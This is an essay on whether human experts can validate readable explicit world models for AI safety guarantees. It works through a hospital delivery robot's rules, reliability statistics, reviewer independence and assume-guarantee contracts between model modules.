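# Human Inspectability and the Validation of Explicit World Models

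## The claim, and what validating a model involves

An explicit world model describes how an environment behaves in a form that a person can read, such as rules, equations, program code, or a causal graph (a diagram of what affects what). Engineers use such models to design aircraft controllers, and epidemiologists use them to simulate outbreaks. The underlying idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out actions there first, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Most current AI systems have no such written model. Whatever they have learned about their surroundings is stored in the numerical parameters of a neural network, where nobody can simply look it up. Some AI safety researchers argue for a return to explicit models, largely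 on the grounds that human experts could check them. That argument depends partly on what people can find by reading a model, so it needs evidence about people as well as about models.

### Six rules for a hospital robot

Take a robot that carries medicines between hospital wards, and a piece of software that plans its trips. The planner works from six rules:

1. A powered door opens when the robot signals it.
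2. Fire doors begin to close 30 seconds after a smoke detector trips.
3. The lift arrives within two minutes of a call.
4. The lift carries up to 500 kilograms.
5. When the fire alarm sounds, the lift goes to the ground floor and opens its doors.
6. When the fire alarm sounds, the robot drives to its holding room on the third floor and is inside within a minute.

This is a tiny explicit world model. Rule 6 concerns the robot itself, but the manufacturer built that response in, so the planner has to treat it as a fact about the world. Real models look less like prose. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022) describes a field test at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, where a robot carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory. The controlling software used a floor plan on which the developers had marked walls,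 doors and traffic lanes. Anyone can look at such a plan and ask whether a marked door is really there. The paper also recommends carefully reviewing the robot's own maps, because automatic mapping can leave phantom obstacles in the middle of a hallway.

The hospital could instead train a neural network on a year of recorded trips, with camera images as input and motor commands as output. The result would be opaque learned behavior, that is, the behavior of a trained system whose internal parameters a person cannot directly interpret. The network might handle doors very well, but nobody could inspect it and find the closing time of the fire doors. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that, from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering, such a network is hard to analyze, and testing can cover only a fraction of the possible cases in any feasible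 time. For language models, they hope in the longer term for "explicit and checkable world models".

Inspectability is the degree to which a person can read the parts of a model and say what each one means. It depends on the reader. A fire officer can read a model written as six English sentences, but perhaps only a programmer could read it if those sentences were rewritten as probability tables in Python. The fire officer is the domain expert, someone who knows the subject being modeled but may not know the modeling language.

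### Two jobs and two kinds of check

Verification means checking that the model is internally correct: the rules do not contradict each other, the code runs, and it matches what the developers meant to write. The word also covers proofs that a system has some property relative to the model, for example that the robot always gets back to its charger if the six rules hold. Validation means checking that the model represents its target accurately enough for its intended use. Intended use is part of the official definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). It matters because a model with no people in it may be adequate for deliveries at three in the morning but useless at noon, when people are around.

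A model can sail through verification and still describe the wrong thing. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models write formal models of nine small games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model that the researchers had written for the game. (A mismatch isn't always a mistake. The comparison can also mark down a model that merely splits one state into two, so the number of faithful models may be higher than 28.)

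Validation takes two forms. In a structural check, someone compares the model's parts and assumptions with what people know of the target, as when the fire officer reads rule 1. In a behavioral check, someone compares the model's outputs with observations, for example by logging a hundred lift calls and looking at the waiting times. Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, puts the structural check first. In system dynamics, a method of simulating causal systems over time, the slogan is "right behavior for the right reasons", and he writes that an equation that conflicts with known causes refutes a model even when the output fits the data.

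Validating a model involves checking its reasons as well as its behavior, because behavior that fits for the wrong reasons tends to stop fitting when conditions change. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Harvard and MIT found that a language model could give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent street map. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. The model would have passed a behavioral check on the unblocked city. People can check an opaque system mostly through its behavior, whereas with an explicit model they can check the reasons too.

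Behavioral checks on explicit models can also be automated. In *Kepler* (Wu, 2026), an AI coding agent works out the rules of unfamiliar computer games and writes them as programs. The agent replays each program against the game's recorded history. When the agent makes a move, a tool compares the program's prediction with the result and, if the two differ, cancels the remaining planned moves. With this loop, Claude Opus 5 reached a perfect score on all 25 public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, though Wu had also developed the system on those games. A program may leave parts of the screen unpredicted, and the comparison cannot fail on those parts, which matters for validation in general.

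### Four ways for the model to be wrong

The robot's six rules contain at least four errors, each of a different kind.

Rule 1 is false. *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (Timmins, 2023), a briefing by the chief fire and life safety officer of California's hospital building regulator, sets out what a hospital must show before it can run automatic delivery vehicles. Under that guidance, smoke detection switches off all powered door openers. A fire officer who reads "a powered door opens when the robot signals it" will probably object at once, but a software engineer probably won't.

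The 30 seconds in Rule 2 is wrong. The same guidance allows fire doors a delay of no more than 10 seconds after smoke detection, or 20 if the detectors are closer together. A reader who sees the 30 on the page needs a second document to know that it is wrong. Rule 4 is harder to check, because someone has to go and read the plate in the lift to verify the 500 kilograms.

The third error is an omission, something relevant in the target that the model leaves out. None of the six rules mentions people. At Tartu the narrow hallways filled up, and the team concluded that the robot ought to wait somewhere safe until a blockage cleared, which their fleet software did not support. A reader of the six rules has no line to object to. She has to think of the missing item herself, and may not do so until she sees a plan go wrong. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize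 World Models*, a 2023 paper on machine-written planning models, has users read the model first, but that reading is not expected to catch every factual error, because users may notice some constraints only in the finished plans.

Rules 5 and 6 together produce an interaction error, which appears only when parts that look correct separately operate together. In an alarm, the lift goes to the ground floor, and the robot reaches its holding room within a minute, at least from the third-floor corridor, where anyone would run the drill. But if the robot is in the lift when the alarm sounds, the lift takes it to the ground floor and stays there, leaving the robot three floors below its holding room. (A separate item on Timmins's list requires hospitals to work out what a vehicle does on the floor to which the alarm has recalled its lift.) A reader who checks the rules one at a time will approve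 both, and has to consider them together to find the error. Six rules make 15 pairs, which would take an afternoon at most to check. Six hundred rules make 179,700 pairs, and some errors appear only when three rules are combined.

So a reader with the right knowledge could spot the false rule on the page, and could spot the wrong number if she had the right one to compare it with. But the omitted part is not on the page, and the interaction error is not in any single line. Barlas's list of tests divides in much the same way. His tests of individual equations and constants involve no simulation, while his "boundary adequacy" test, which checks for things the model leaves out, is among the tests that involve running the model.

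### The claim, premise by premise

People who say that experts can validate an explicit model more easily than an opaque system are making several claims at once:

1. Experts can understand the parts of the model.
2. An expert who understands a part will notice if it is wrong.
3. If all the parts pass, the whole is sound.
4. The effort is less than it would take to validate an opaque system to the same standard.

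These premises can fail separately. In the robot model, premise 1 holds for all six rules. Premise 2 fails for the lift's weight limit, which an expert can understand perfectly and still wrongly approve. Premise 3 fails for rules 5 and 6. It also fails for the omission, because an expert can't inspect a part that is missing from the model.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Comprehension tests, which ask people what a given model predicts, bear on premise 1. Premise 2 needs tests on models with known errors, to measure the detection rate, which is the share of those errors that a checker finds. Audits of published models also help, but they count only the errors the auditors noticed. The evidence for premise 3 comes partly from mathematics and partly from the track record of large models, and this premise matters more to anyone who wants to assemble a world model out of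 separate modules. Premise 4 needs figures in hours and money for both kinds of system.

Premise 4 depends on the words "to the same standard". Suppose a week of reading finds half the errors in an explicit model, and a year of testing finds nine tenths of the errors in an opaque one. Reading took less time but found a smaller share of the errors, so we can't tell which system is easier to validate. The claim is comparative, though, so reading doesn't have to work well, only better than the alternative for the same effort.

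### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, presents the most developed plan that relies on this claim. It proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, each built from three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, for example by requiring that a robot never block an escape route. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, and either result is relative to the world model. The British research agency ARIA later funded related work as its Safeguarded AI programme.

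Without a world model, a verifier can only establish what the system outputs for a given input. The world model connects outputs to outcomes, such as a person who cannot get past a parked robot. The AI system itself can stay opaque, which is an advantage, but the world model then has to be trusted. If rule 1 is false, a proof that relies on it is still correct, but the robot still ends up in front of a dead door. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, and infer that the world model "ideally should be interpretable and understandable". Their definition of a guaranteed safe system also requires the model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, so a model that omits one does not meet the definition.

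A footnote in their paper illustrates how accurate the model has to be. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 37% over a thousand steps. Raising it to 99% requires an error rate of about one in a hundred thousand.

They sort ways of getting a world model into six levels, by how much safety each would give "if successfully implemented":

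- Level 0: no world model. The assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature.
- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-written, that are "fully audited by human domain experts".
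- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Level 3 depends most on the claim about experts. Its one-line definition sets no detection rate or procedure, so "fully audited" could mean anything from one careful reading to years of work. Ranking Level 3 above Level 2 also assumes that the audit works, which is what premises 2 and 3 assert. And since a machine may have written the model, the experts may be auditing text that no other expert has thought through.

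Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can be easier to read than an AI system's policy (its decision procedure), as in chess, where the rules are much simpler than any policy for playing well. That seems right for chess, but a hospital has no prewritten rulebook that everything in it obeys. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "ultimately an empirical question" whether the world model or the policy is easier to make interpretable in a given domain. They also argue that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model, even if it isn't simpler, at least makes them explicit. The six rules do state the assumption that doors open on request, but they leave out the assumption that corridors are empty, which the model also makes.

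Dalrymple and colleagues make their largest concession about human behavior, which a world model will often have to cover. They find it "dubious" that such a model could be both interpretable and highly accurate, not least because it would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. In some cases, they write, there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two. They propose using a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of things a person might do instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for everything in the set. For the robot, the set could be defined by one short rule, that a person in the corridor may walk in any direction at up to two meters per second. This rule is very easy to read, but a robot that must be safe against every such walk might have to stand still through a busy lunchtime. Someone also still has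 to judge whether the set is wide enough to cover a nurse running with a trolley.

### More recent advocates

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that engineers trust a device because they have a simple theory of it, which lets them infer from a few successful tests that it will work in thousands of untested cases. For a large neural network, he says, the only available theory is the list of its billions of connection weights, so passing a test shows nothing beyond that test. He illustrates this with a multiplier that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin, where 120 correct answers give no assurance that the next will be correct. He concludes that world models should be symbolic or conventional software.

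It's a good illustration, but an awkward one, because the table is readable and still hard to validate. Each line is a fact that a schoolchild could check, yet the only way to validate the table is to go through all of it. A pocket calculator, unlike the table, has a short description with a great many consequences. A very long explicit world model might have readable lines but no such description. Worden also shares the worry about people, and calls a model of the human social world "a daunting research challenge".

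*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that safety assurance needs explicit reasoning about assumptions, causes and operating limits as well as predictive accuracy. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes models meant to supply this reasoning, describes them as "interpretable, structured, and machine-verifiable", and illustrates the method with examples from autonomous driving. Such examples can make premise 1 plausible, but they don't measure how many errors a reader would find.

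*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports the advocates' most striking results, from a comparison on two symbolic tasks. A world model in verified code predicted every transition exactly, while the accuracy of every learned model fell to zero on cases far outside its training data. The code was also the only entry the paper marked as auditable. But the code model needed no training data because it started from the rules of the task. The comparison therefore shows how much a correct explicit model is worth, but it leaves out the earlier step in which a hospital would have to find out whether its six rules are true.

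## Theoretical arguments: what reading can establish and what only testing can

Under Rule 5 of the hospital robot's model, the lift goes to the ground floor and opens its doors when the fire alarm sounds. The rule covers alarms at night, alarms with a bed in the lift, and kinds of alarm the hospital has never had. If a fire officer knows the rule is true, reading it settles all of these cases in a few seconds, while a test of the lift settles only one. This is the best argument for checking a model by reading it, and it is strongest for rare events, which a test program may never encounter.

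Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, put the argument into mathematical form. They write about safety-critical software, but the reasoning also applies to rules. Suppose careful checking justifies a probability P that a program contains no fault that could cause an accident. A program without such faults never causes an accident, so the probability of safe operation is at least P, however long the program is used and whatever mix of situations comes up. For a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime, an engineer who wants to be 90% sure of no accident could show that it fails on at most one demand in 100,000. A justified 90% belief that the program has no such faults gives the same confidence, and still gives it if the system stays in service ten times as long.

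### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the hospital runs n independent trials and none of them fails. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons who were reporting zero complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can't rule out a death rate of 3%. For the robot, 3,000 trips without a failure give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000.

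Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a real case in which an electricity company wanted to show a regulator that the software protecting a nuclear reactor would fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands to shut it down. For 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated demands in a row without a failure. Littlewood and Wright also calculated that if the software fails on the 1,000th demand and the engineers fix the fault, the repaired system should have to pass a longer test of 5,635 demands without a failure, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor.

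One in 1,000 is a modest target compared with a commonly quoted requirement for airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They show that if an observer with no prior opinion about a system watches it run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for at least another t hours without failing. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

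The bound also applies only to the mix of situations in the sample, called the "operational profile". Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calls this one of the main problems with reliability testing. Suppose that one robot trip in 10,000 coincides with a fire alarm, and that the robot blocks the escape route every time. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 ordinary trips include no alarm, so the robot will probably pass. The bound of 1 in 1,000 is still correct, because the robot fails on only one trip in 10,000, but the test provides almost no evidence about what the robot does in a fire. The mix can also change after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that completes a million miles safely, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

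### Where the reader's confidence comes from

The fire officer's confidence in rule 5 also depends on testing. She knows how lifts behave in alarms because she has watched drills and because her standards are based on experience with many lifts. One reading can replace many tests partly because other people have already run them. No such record exists for a rule about how patients on a new ward will react to a robot, so although she can read that rule just as quickly, her approval is much weaker evidence that it is correct.

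In Bayesian terms, reading supplies a prior belief and testing updates it. Littlewood and Strigini show how much the prior matters when the required reliability is very high. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million before testing starts. Littlewood and Strigini also show how slowly a track record justifies such a belief. If a method has succeeded on all n of the products it was used for, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes out of ten. An expert audit procedure would have to build its track record in the same way, on models whose quality later became known.

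A fairly weak prior can still be useful when combined with testing. Suppose that checking a product by reading it justifies only a 50% belief that it is fault-free, and the product then runs for a year without failing. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that its chance of surviving a second year is above 80% even in the worst case. If x is the chance that a faulty version survives a year, the chance of a clean second year after a clean first one is (1 + x²)/(1 + x), which never falls below about 83%. A faulty version that fails often would probably have failed in the first year, and one that fails rarely will probably survive the second. Over much longer periods, the worst case falls back towards the original 50%, so the argument again depends on the reading.

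### The missing error rate

Reading doesn't give a value for P. Strigini and Povyakalo write that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions, including inspections, brings a failure rate below a given number. Even an exact count of the remaining faults wouldn't give the failure rate, because some faults cause errors far more often than others. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Asking the expert for a number doesn't solve this problem. People estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and quickly learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but an expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates.

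Proofs have a similar gap because they hold only relative to a model, which may not match the real system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers outside software allow for such a mismatch by building in a margin, such as a beam thicker than the calculation requires. For software, it is often unclear what the equivalent margin would be.

This affects the (1 − ε)^n bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give for a guarantee over n steps. The model gets the first step right with probability at least 1 − ε, and it gets each later step right with probability at least 1 − ε if all the earlier steps were right. Multiplying these probabilities gives the bound.

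The bound holds even if the steps aren't independent, as long as ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the bound weakens to 1 − nε, which is zero instead of 37% when ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000. Both bounds are worst cases. Errors may cluster in a few runs and leave most runs without any, and a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm.

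Testing could provide a figure for ε. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of at most 1 in 100,000, and by the 3/n rule, showing that takes 300,000 clean steps. If a step is one minute of driving, the hospital has to compare the model with reality day and night for about seven months. Testing complete 1,000-step missions without a model would take just as long, because showing that 99% of missions succeed requires 300 clean missions, which is also 300,000 steps. So for one robot doing one job, the proof saves no testing. The hospital saves testing when it installs a new planner, because it can verify the planner against the same model without repeating the seven months. But the old figure for ε applies only if the new planner takes the robot into the kinds of situation where the hospital tested the model.

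### Adding more reviewers

Adding more readers can catch errors that one reader misses. If each reviewer finds any given error with probability p, independently of the others, k reviewers together miss an expected share (1 − p)^k of the errors. Five such reviewers who each find half of the errors would miss about 3%.

The result of that calculation depends mostly on the assumption of independence. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same hope in software engineering, where several teams write their own versions of a program so that the other versions can outvote one that makes a mistake. In experiments, this improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle. If version A fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so version B is more likely to fail on it too.

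Errors in a model also vary in difficulty. Suppose each reviewer finds 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. The average detection rate is still 50%, but extra reviewers help far less:

| Reviewers | Share missed if all errors are equally hard | Share missed if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
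| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

These detection rates are made up for illustration, and only experiments with real readers can measure the actual ones. Omissions are even harder to catch, because p, the chance that a reviewer notices an error, may be close to zero for some of them. If one error in ten is an omission that nobody with the reviewers' training would think of, they will miss more than 10% of the errors no matter how many reviewers the hospital hires.

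Adding a reviewer with different expertise helps more than adding another with the same expertise. Suppose a fire officer finds 90% of the fire-safety errors and 10% of the software errors, and an engineer does the reverse. Together they miss 9% of each kind. Two fire officers would miss 1% of the fire-safety errors and 81% of the software errors.

### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

Reviewers who check rules one at a time will still miss errors that come from rules interacting. The number of pairs among n rules is n(n − 1)/2, so doubling the rules roughly quadruples the pairs. At ten minutes a rule, one person could read 600 rules in 100 hours. Those rules form 179,700 pairs, which at one minute each would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. They also form nearly 36 million triples, which at the same rate would take about 300 working years.

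Most pairs of rules don't interact, so a reviewer can skip many of them if she knows which. She can't reliably choose by looking for rules that mention the same object. Rule 6, which sends the robot to its holding room, never mentions the lift, yet it conflicts with rule 5 whenever the robot is in the lift. Having the rules in formal language lets a computer search combinations much faster than a person can, but someone has to specify what counts as a bad result.

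In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes simulatable models from decomposable ones. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, such as a branch in a decision tree that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton also lists algorithmic transparency, which concerns how well people understand the training procedure. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats every simulatable model as decomposable, but a decomposable model is not simulatable if it is too large to think about as a whole. The terms are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can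 trace a decision through them.

The six rules are both simulatable and decomposable, while six hundred rules of the same sort are only decomposable. Decomposability is enough for premise 1 of the claim about experts, that they can understand the parts. But finding an interaction error by thought alone requires something closer to simulation. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

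He also notes that simulatability might refer either to the size of a model or to the work needed for one prediction, because the size can grow much faster than the work. In Worden's giant multiplication table, for example, one answer takes a single lookup however long the table is. World models also have the opposite difficulty, since a planner runs them for many steps, and a person who can follow one step of the robot's model may not be able to follow a thousand.

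The parts of a decomposable model can still mislead a reader. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. An expert who reads that weight by itself could easily reject a correct model or approve a bad one.

### Sullivan's objection: the evidence is outside the model

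A person may be able to keep a whole model in mind and still have no reason to believe it. Sullivan's example in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* is Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, which he designed with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the closest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind. This repeats until no coin moves, and the board ends up segregated even though the threshold is so low.

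Anyone can follow every step of Schelling's segregation model. But when Schelling introduced it, Sullivan writes, no evidence connected the personal preferences it assumes to segregation in actual cities. The model showed only how segregation could arise. Empirical work many years later gave it some limited support, without any change to its rules. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty", and argues that this, more than opacity, stops a model from helping people understand the world.

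She supports this by comparing three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Its link is strong, because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma.
- One, called deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its link is weaker, partly because it seems to pick up earlier doctors' decisions to order a test.
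- One guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, but many of the features it tracked were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for profile pictures.

Schelling's model is an awkward case for premise 2, that an expert who understands a part will notice if it is wrong. An economist could have understood the model's rule perfectly and found it plausible without having any evidence for or against it. Much of the work of validating a model like this is studying cities.

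Still, the link is harder to separate from the inside of the model than Sullivan's argument suggests. She mentions a classifier that told dogs from wolves by the snow in the background. It would have kept scoring well on more photographs from the same source. People had to find out what it was relying on to discover that the link was bad, and that is easier when they can read the model. Sullivan herself accepts rough methods of looking inside, such as maps that highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result.

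*Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (Sullivan, 2022), a reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, argues that which details matter depends on what one is trying to understand. A subway map has to get the connections between stations right, but how a computer calculates them makes no difference to a passenger. Sullivan maintains that validation depends largely on external evidence. With a world model behind a safety proof, though, one is trying to understand every effect that the safety specification covers, so a great many details matter. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), also by Sullivan, argues that when errors would have serious consequences, people should demand both stronger external validation and more transparency about a model's inferences. Her position therefore gives little support to dropping readability where safety is at stake.

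Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, disputes the comparison with Schelling's model. She argues that a trained network already has an empirical connection to the world through its data, but its users don't know the causal mechanism behind the correlations it has found. She calls this "mechanism uncertainty". On that view, an explicit causal model has a definite advantage because it states a proposed mechanism that an expert can dispute. But the model may rest on far less data than the network does, so the expert's agreement can't replace a check of the model's behavior.

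### The smallest model may be unreadable

The arguments so far concern the difficulty of checking a model that is already readable. But developers also want models that take little compute to run, and Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove results about how that aim can conflict with interpretability. They consider world models as simulated environments for testing AI agents. An agent interacts with its environment only through its actions and observations. Many different models can produce exactly the same statistics for these, so no agent, however intelligent, could tell the models apart. Developers can therefore choose among them by other criteria, such as size.

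One way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave identically, which does no harm to readability. Sometimes a smaller model exists that merging can't reach. Imagine that the robot's surroundings have four hidden states, and that in each minute the lift is late, the corridor is blocked, or neither happens:

| Hidden state | Lift late | Corridor blocked | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quiet | 10% | 10% | 80% |
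| Lift busy | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Corridor busy | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Both busy | 30% | 30% | 40% |

No two rows are the same, so none can be merged. But the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first. If this also held for every longer sequence of events, a programmer could delete "both busy" and replace it with one part "lift busy", plus one part "corridor busy", minus one part "all quiet". The predictions would stay exact, but the model would now contain a negative probability, which a fire officer could not interpret.

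Rosas and colleagues show that if developers allow negative probabilities, they can always reduce a finite model of this kind to the minimum number of states. The resulting model is opaque, and nobody can simulate its internal history, because a computer can't draw a state with a negative probability. They also describe two alternatives that are easier to interpret. One is the smallest model whose state depends only on what the agent has done and observed so far, which shows what an agent could learn about its environment. Developers can run the other backward from a bad outcome to see how it came about, although not every model allows this. No single model is best for all of these purposes.

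The trade-off is proved only for smaller models that reproduce the statistics perfectly, and the paper leaves approximate models to future work. Its notion of interpretability concerns what researchers can learn about agents and outcomes from the model's states, which differs from a fire officer's notion. A model with ten million ordinary states and no negative probabilities would be too long for anyone to read in full, but it could still do well by the paper's standard.

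## Whether modules checked separately make a valid whole

Dividing a model into modules greatly reduces the number of combinations to check. If the hospital divides its 600 rules into 20 modules of 30, each module contains 435 pairs of rules. Reviewers then have 8,700 pairs of rules to check inside the modules, plus 190 pairs of modules, instead of 179,700 pairs of rules. The lift engineer can check the lift module, the fire officer the alarm module, and a nurse the module on ward routines. The hope behind compositional validation is that their approval of the modules is enough to validate the whole model, so that nobody has to check all of it.

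The US military has worked on this idea for decades. *Theory and Practice for Simulation Interconnection* (Page, 2007) describes a belief that each armed service could best model its own capabilities, and that anyone who needed those capabilities should connect to that service's simulation. *Models, Composability, and Validity* (Weisel, 2004) lists lower costs and more valid results among the benefits developers expected from reusable components. But Page writes that the defense community, though reasonably good at passing data between simulations, has no good way to reason about what the connected simulations mean.

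### The assume-guarantee rule

Computer scientists have a standard method for proving things about modules, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each module gets a contract with two parts. One is an assumption about the module's surroundings, and the other is a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does. The lift and the robot might have these contracts:

| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
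| Lift | The power is on and the load is at most 500 kg | The lift arrives within two minutes of a call |
| Robot | The lift arrives within two minutes of a call | The loaded robot weighs at most 200 kg, and a delivery takes at most ten minutes |

The proof then goes as follows:

1. The lift engineer shows that the lift keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds. She doesn't need to know anything about the robot.
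2. The robot engineer does the same for the robot.
3. Someone compares the contracts and shows that each module's guarantee supplies what the other needs. A 200 kg robot is within the lift's limit, and the robot needs exactly the two minutes that the lift guarantees.
4. Someone shows that the reasoning isn't circular.
5. Any assumption that neither module supplies becomes an assumption of the whole. Here, the power has to be on and other users must not overload the lift.

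If all five steps succeed, a delivery takes at most ten minutes under the conditions left over from step 5.

Step 4 is easy here because the robot's weight doesn't depend on the lift. It is harder when each guarantee depends on the other. If the guarantees only rule out bad events, the proof can proceed one moment at a time. Both assumptions hold at the start, and each module keeps its guarantee for one moment longer than its assumption has held, so neither module can be the first to fail. This doesn't work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If two robots meet in a narrow corridor, and each has a contract that it will eventually drive on if the other one does, both can wait forever without breaking either contract.

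Contracts can expose the conflict between rules 5 and 6. Rule 6 guarantees that the robot will be in its third-floor holding room within a minute of a fire alarm. To prove that, the robot engineer needs an assumption, perhaps that the robot is never in the lift when the alarm sounds. No other module guarantees this, so step 3 fails, which reveals the problem. But she writes the assumption down only because she has to prove the guarantee. If she just reads rule 6 and finds it reasonable, she may never think of the lift.

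### Contracts can agree and still be false

An assume-guarantee proof shows that the whole is correct relative to the contracts. The contracts are claims about the world, and someone still has to check whether they are true. If the lift takes four minutes at visiting time, the two-minute guarantee is false, but the comparison in step 3 can't reveal the mistake because the robot's assumption matches the guarantee.

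In *Composability*, an appendix to a US National Research Council report on defense modeling, Davis (2006) distinguishes several ways in which two connected models can fail to fit. One model may be unable to read the other's output. The same term may mean different things in each, as with "force ratio", which could describe a whole theater of war or a single skirmish. Or the meaning may match, but one model may calculate the number in a way that doesn't suit the other, for example by supplying the sea surface temperature to a sensor model that needs an average along a path through the water. Davis adds validity as a further requirement, because the assumptions behind two models can be consistent but wrong.

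Software can help with the earlier problems. For a dissertation, King (2009) developed a program that compares sets of assertions about models. It found potential conflicts between ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a subject) that had already passed as consistent. But a false belief shared by both modelers would not show up as a conflict.

A contract can also be true when an expert checks it and become false once the modules operate together. Suppose the lift engineer timed the lift carefully last year, and it always came within two minutes. The hospital then buys ten robots, which all call the lift at the change of shift, and the wait doubles. Her finding was correct for the lift as it was then, but validation is always for an intended use, and serving ten robots is a new use.

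This kind of interference is normal in simulation. *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023), a research roadmap, says that existing ways of combining software seem insufficient for simulation models, because the submodels run in parallel and affect each other. It recommends stating a boundary for each submodel, including the quantities it may depend on and those it might change. The lift's boundary would then have to include the number of robots. The roadmap adds that modelers in many fields combine models by merging their internals. Climate modelers adjust modules to fit one another until the boundaries blur, which philosophers of science call "fuzzy modularity". An expert who approved a module before such changes has not checked the version in use.

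Wayne's *Why Specifications Don't Compose* defines composition as joining two specifications so that both keep all their properties and nobody has to look inside either. Rules 5 and 6 can't be composed in this sense, because at least one of them has to change once the lift and the robot share a building.

### How errors grow across a join

The contracts so far were either true or false, but most models are only approximately right. Suppose one module predicts how many people are in a corridor, and a second module uses that number to predict the robot's travel time. The first module's count is off by at most e1. When the second module gets the correct count, its prediction is off by at most e2. Changing the second module's input by one unit changes its output by at most L units, where L is called its amplification. The total error in the predicted travel time is then at most e2 + L × e1.

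This holds because the second module's error is at most e2 when it is given the true count. Using the predicted count instead changes the input by at most e1, and so changes the output by at most L × e1. If the count is within 2 people, each extra person adds at most 5 seconds, and the travel-time module is accurate to 10 seconds, the total error is at most 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 seconds.

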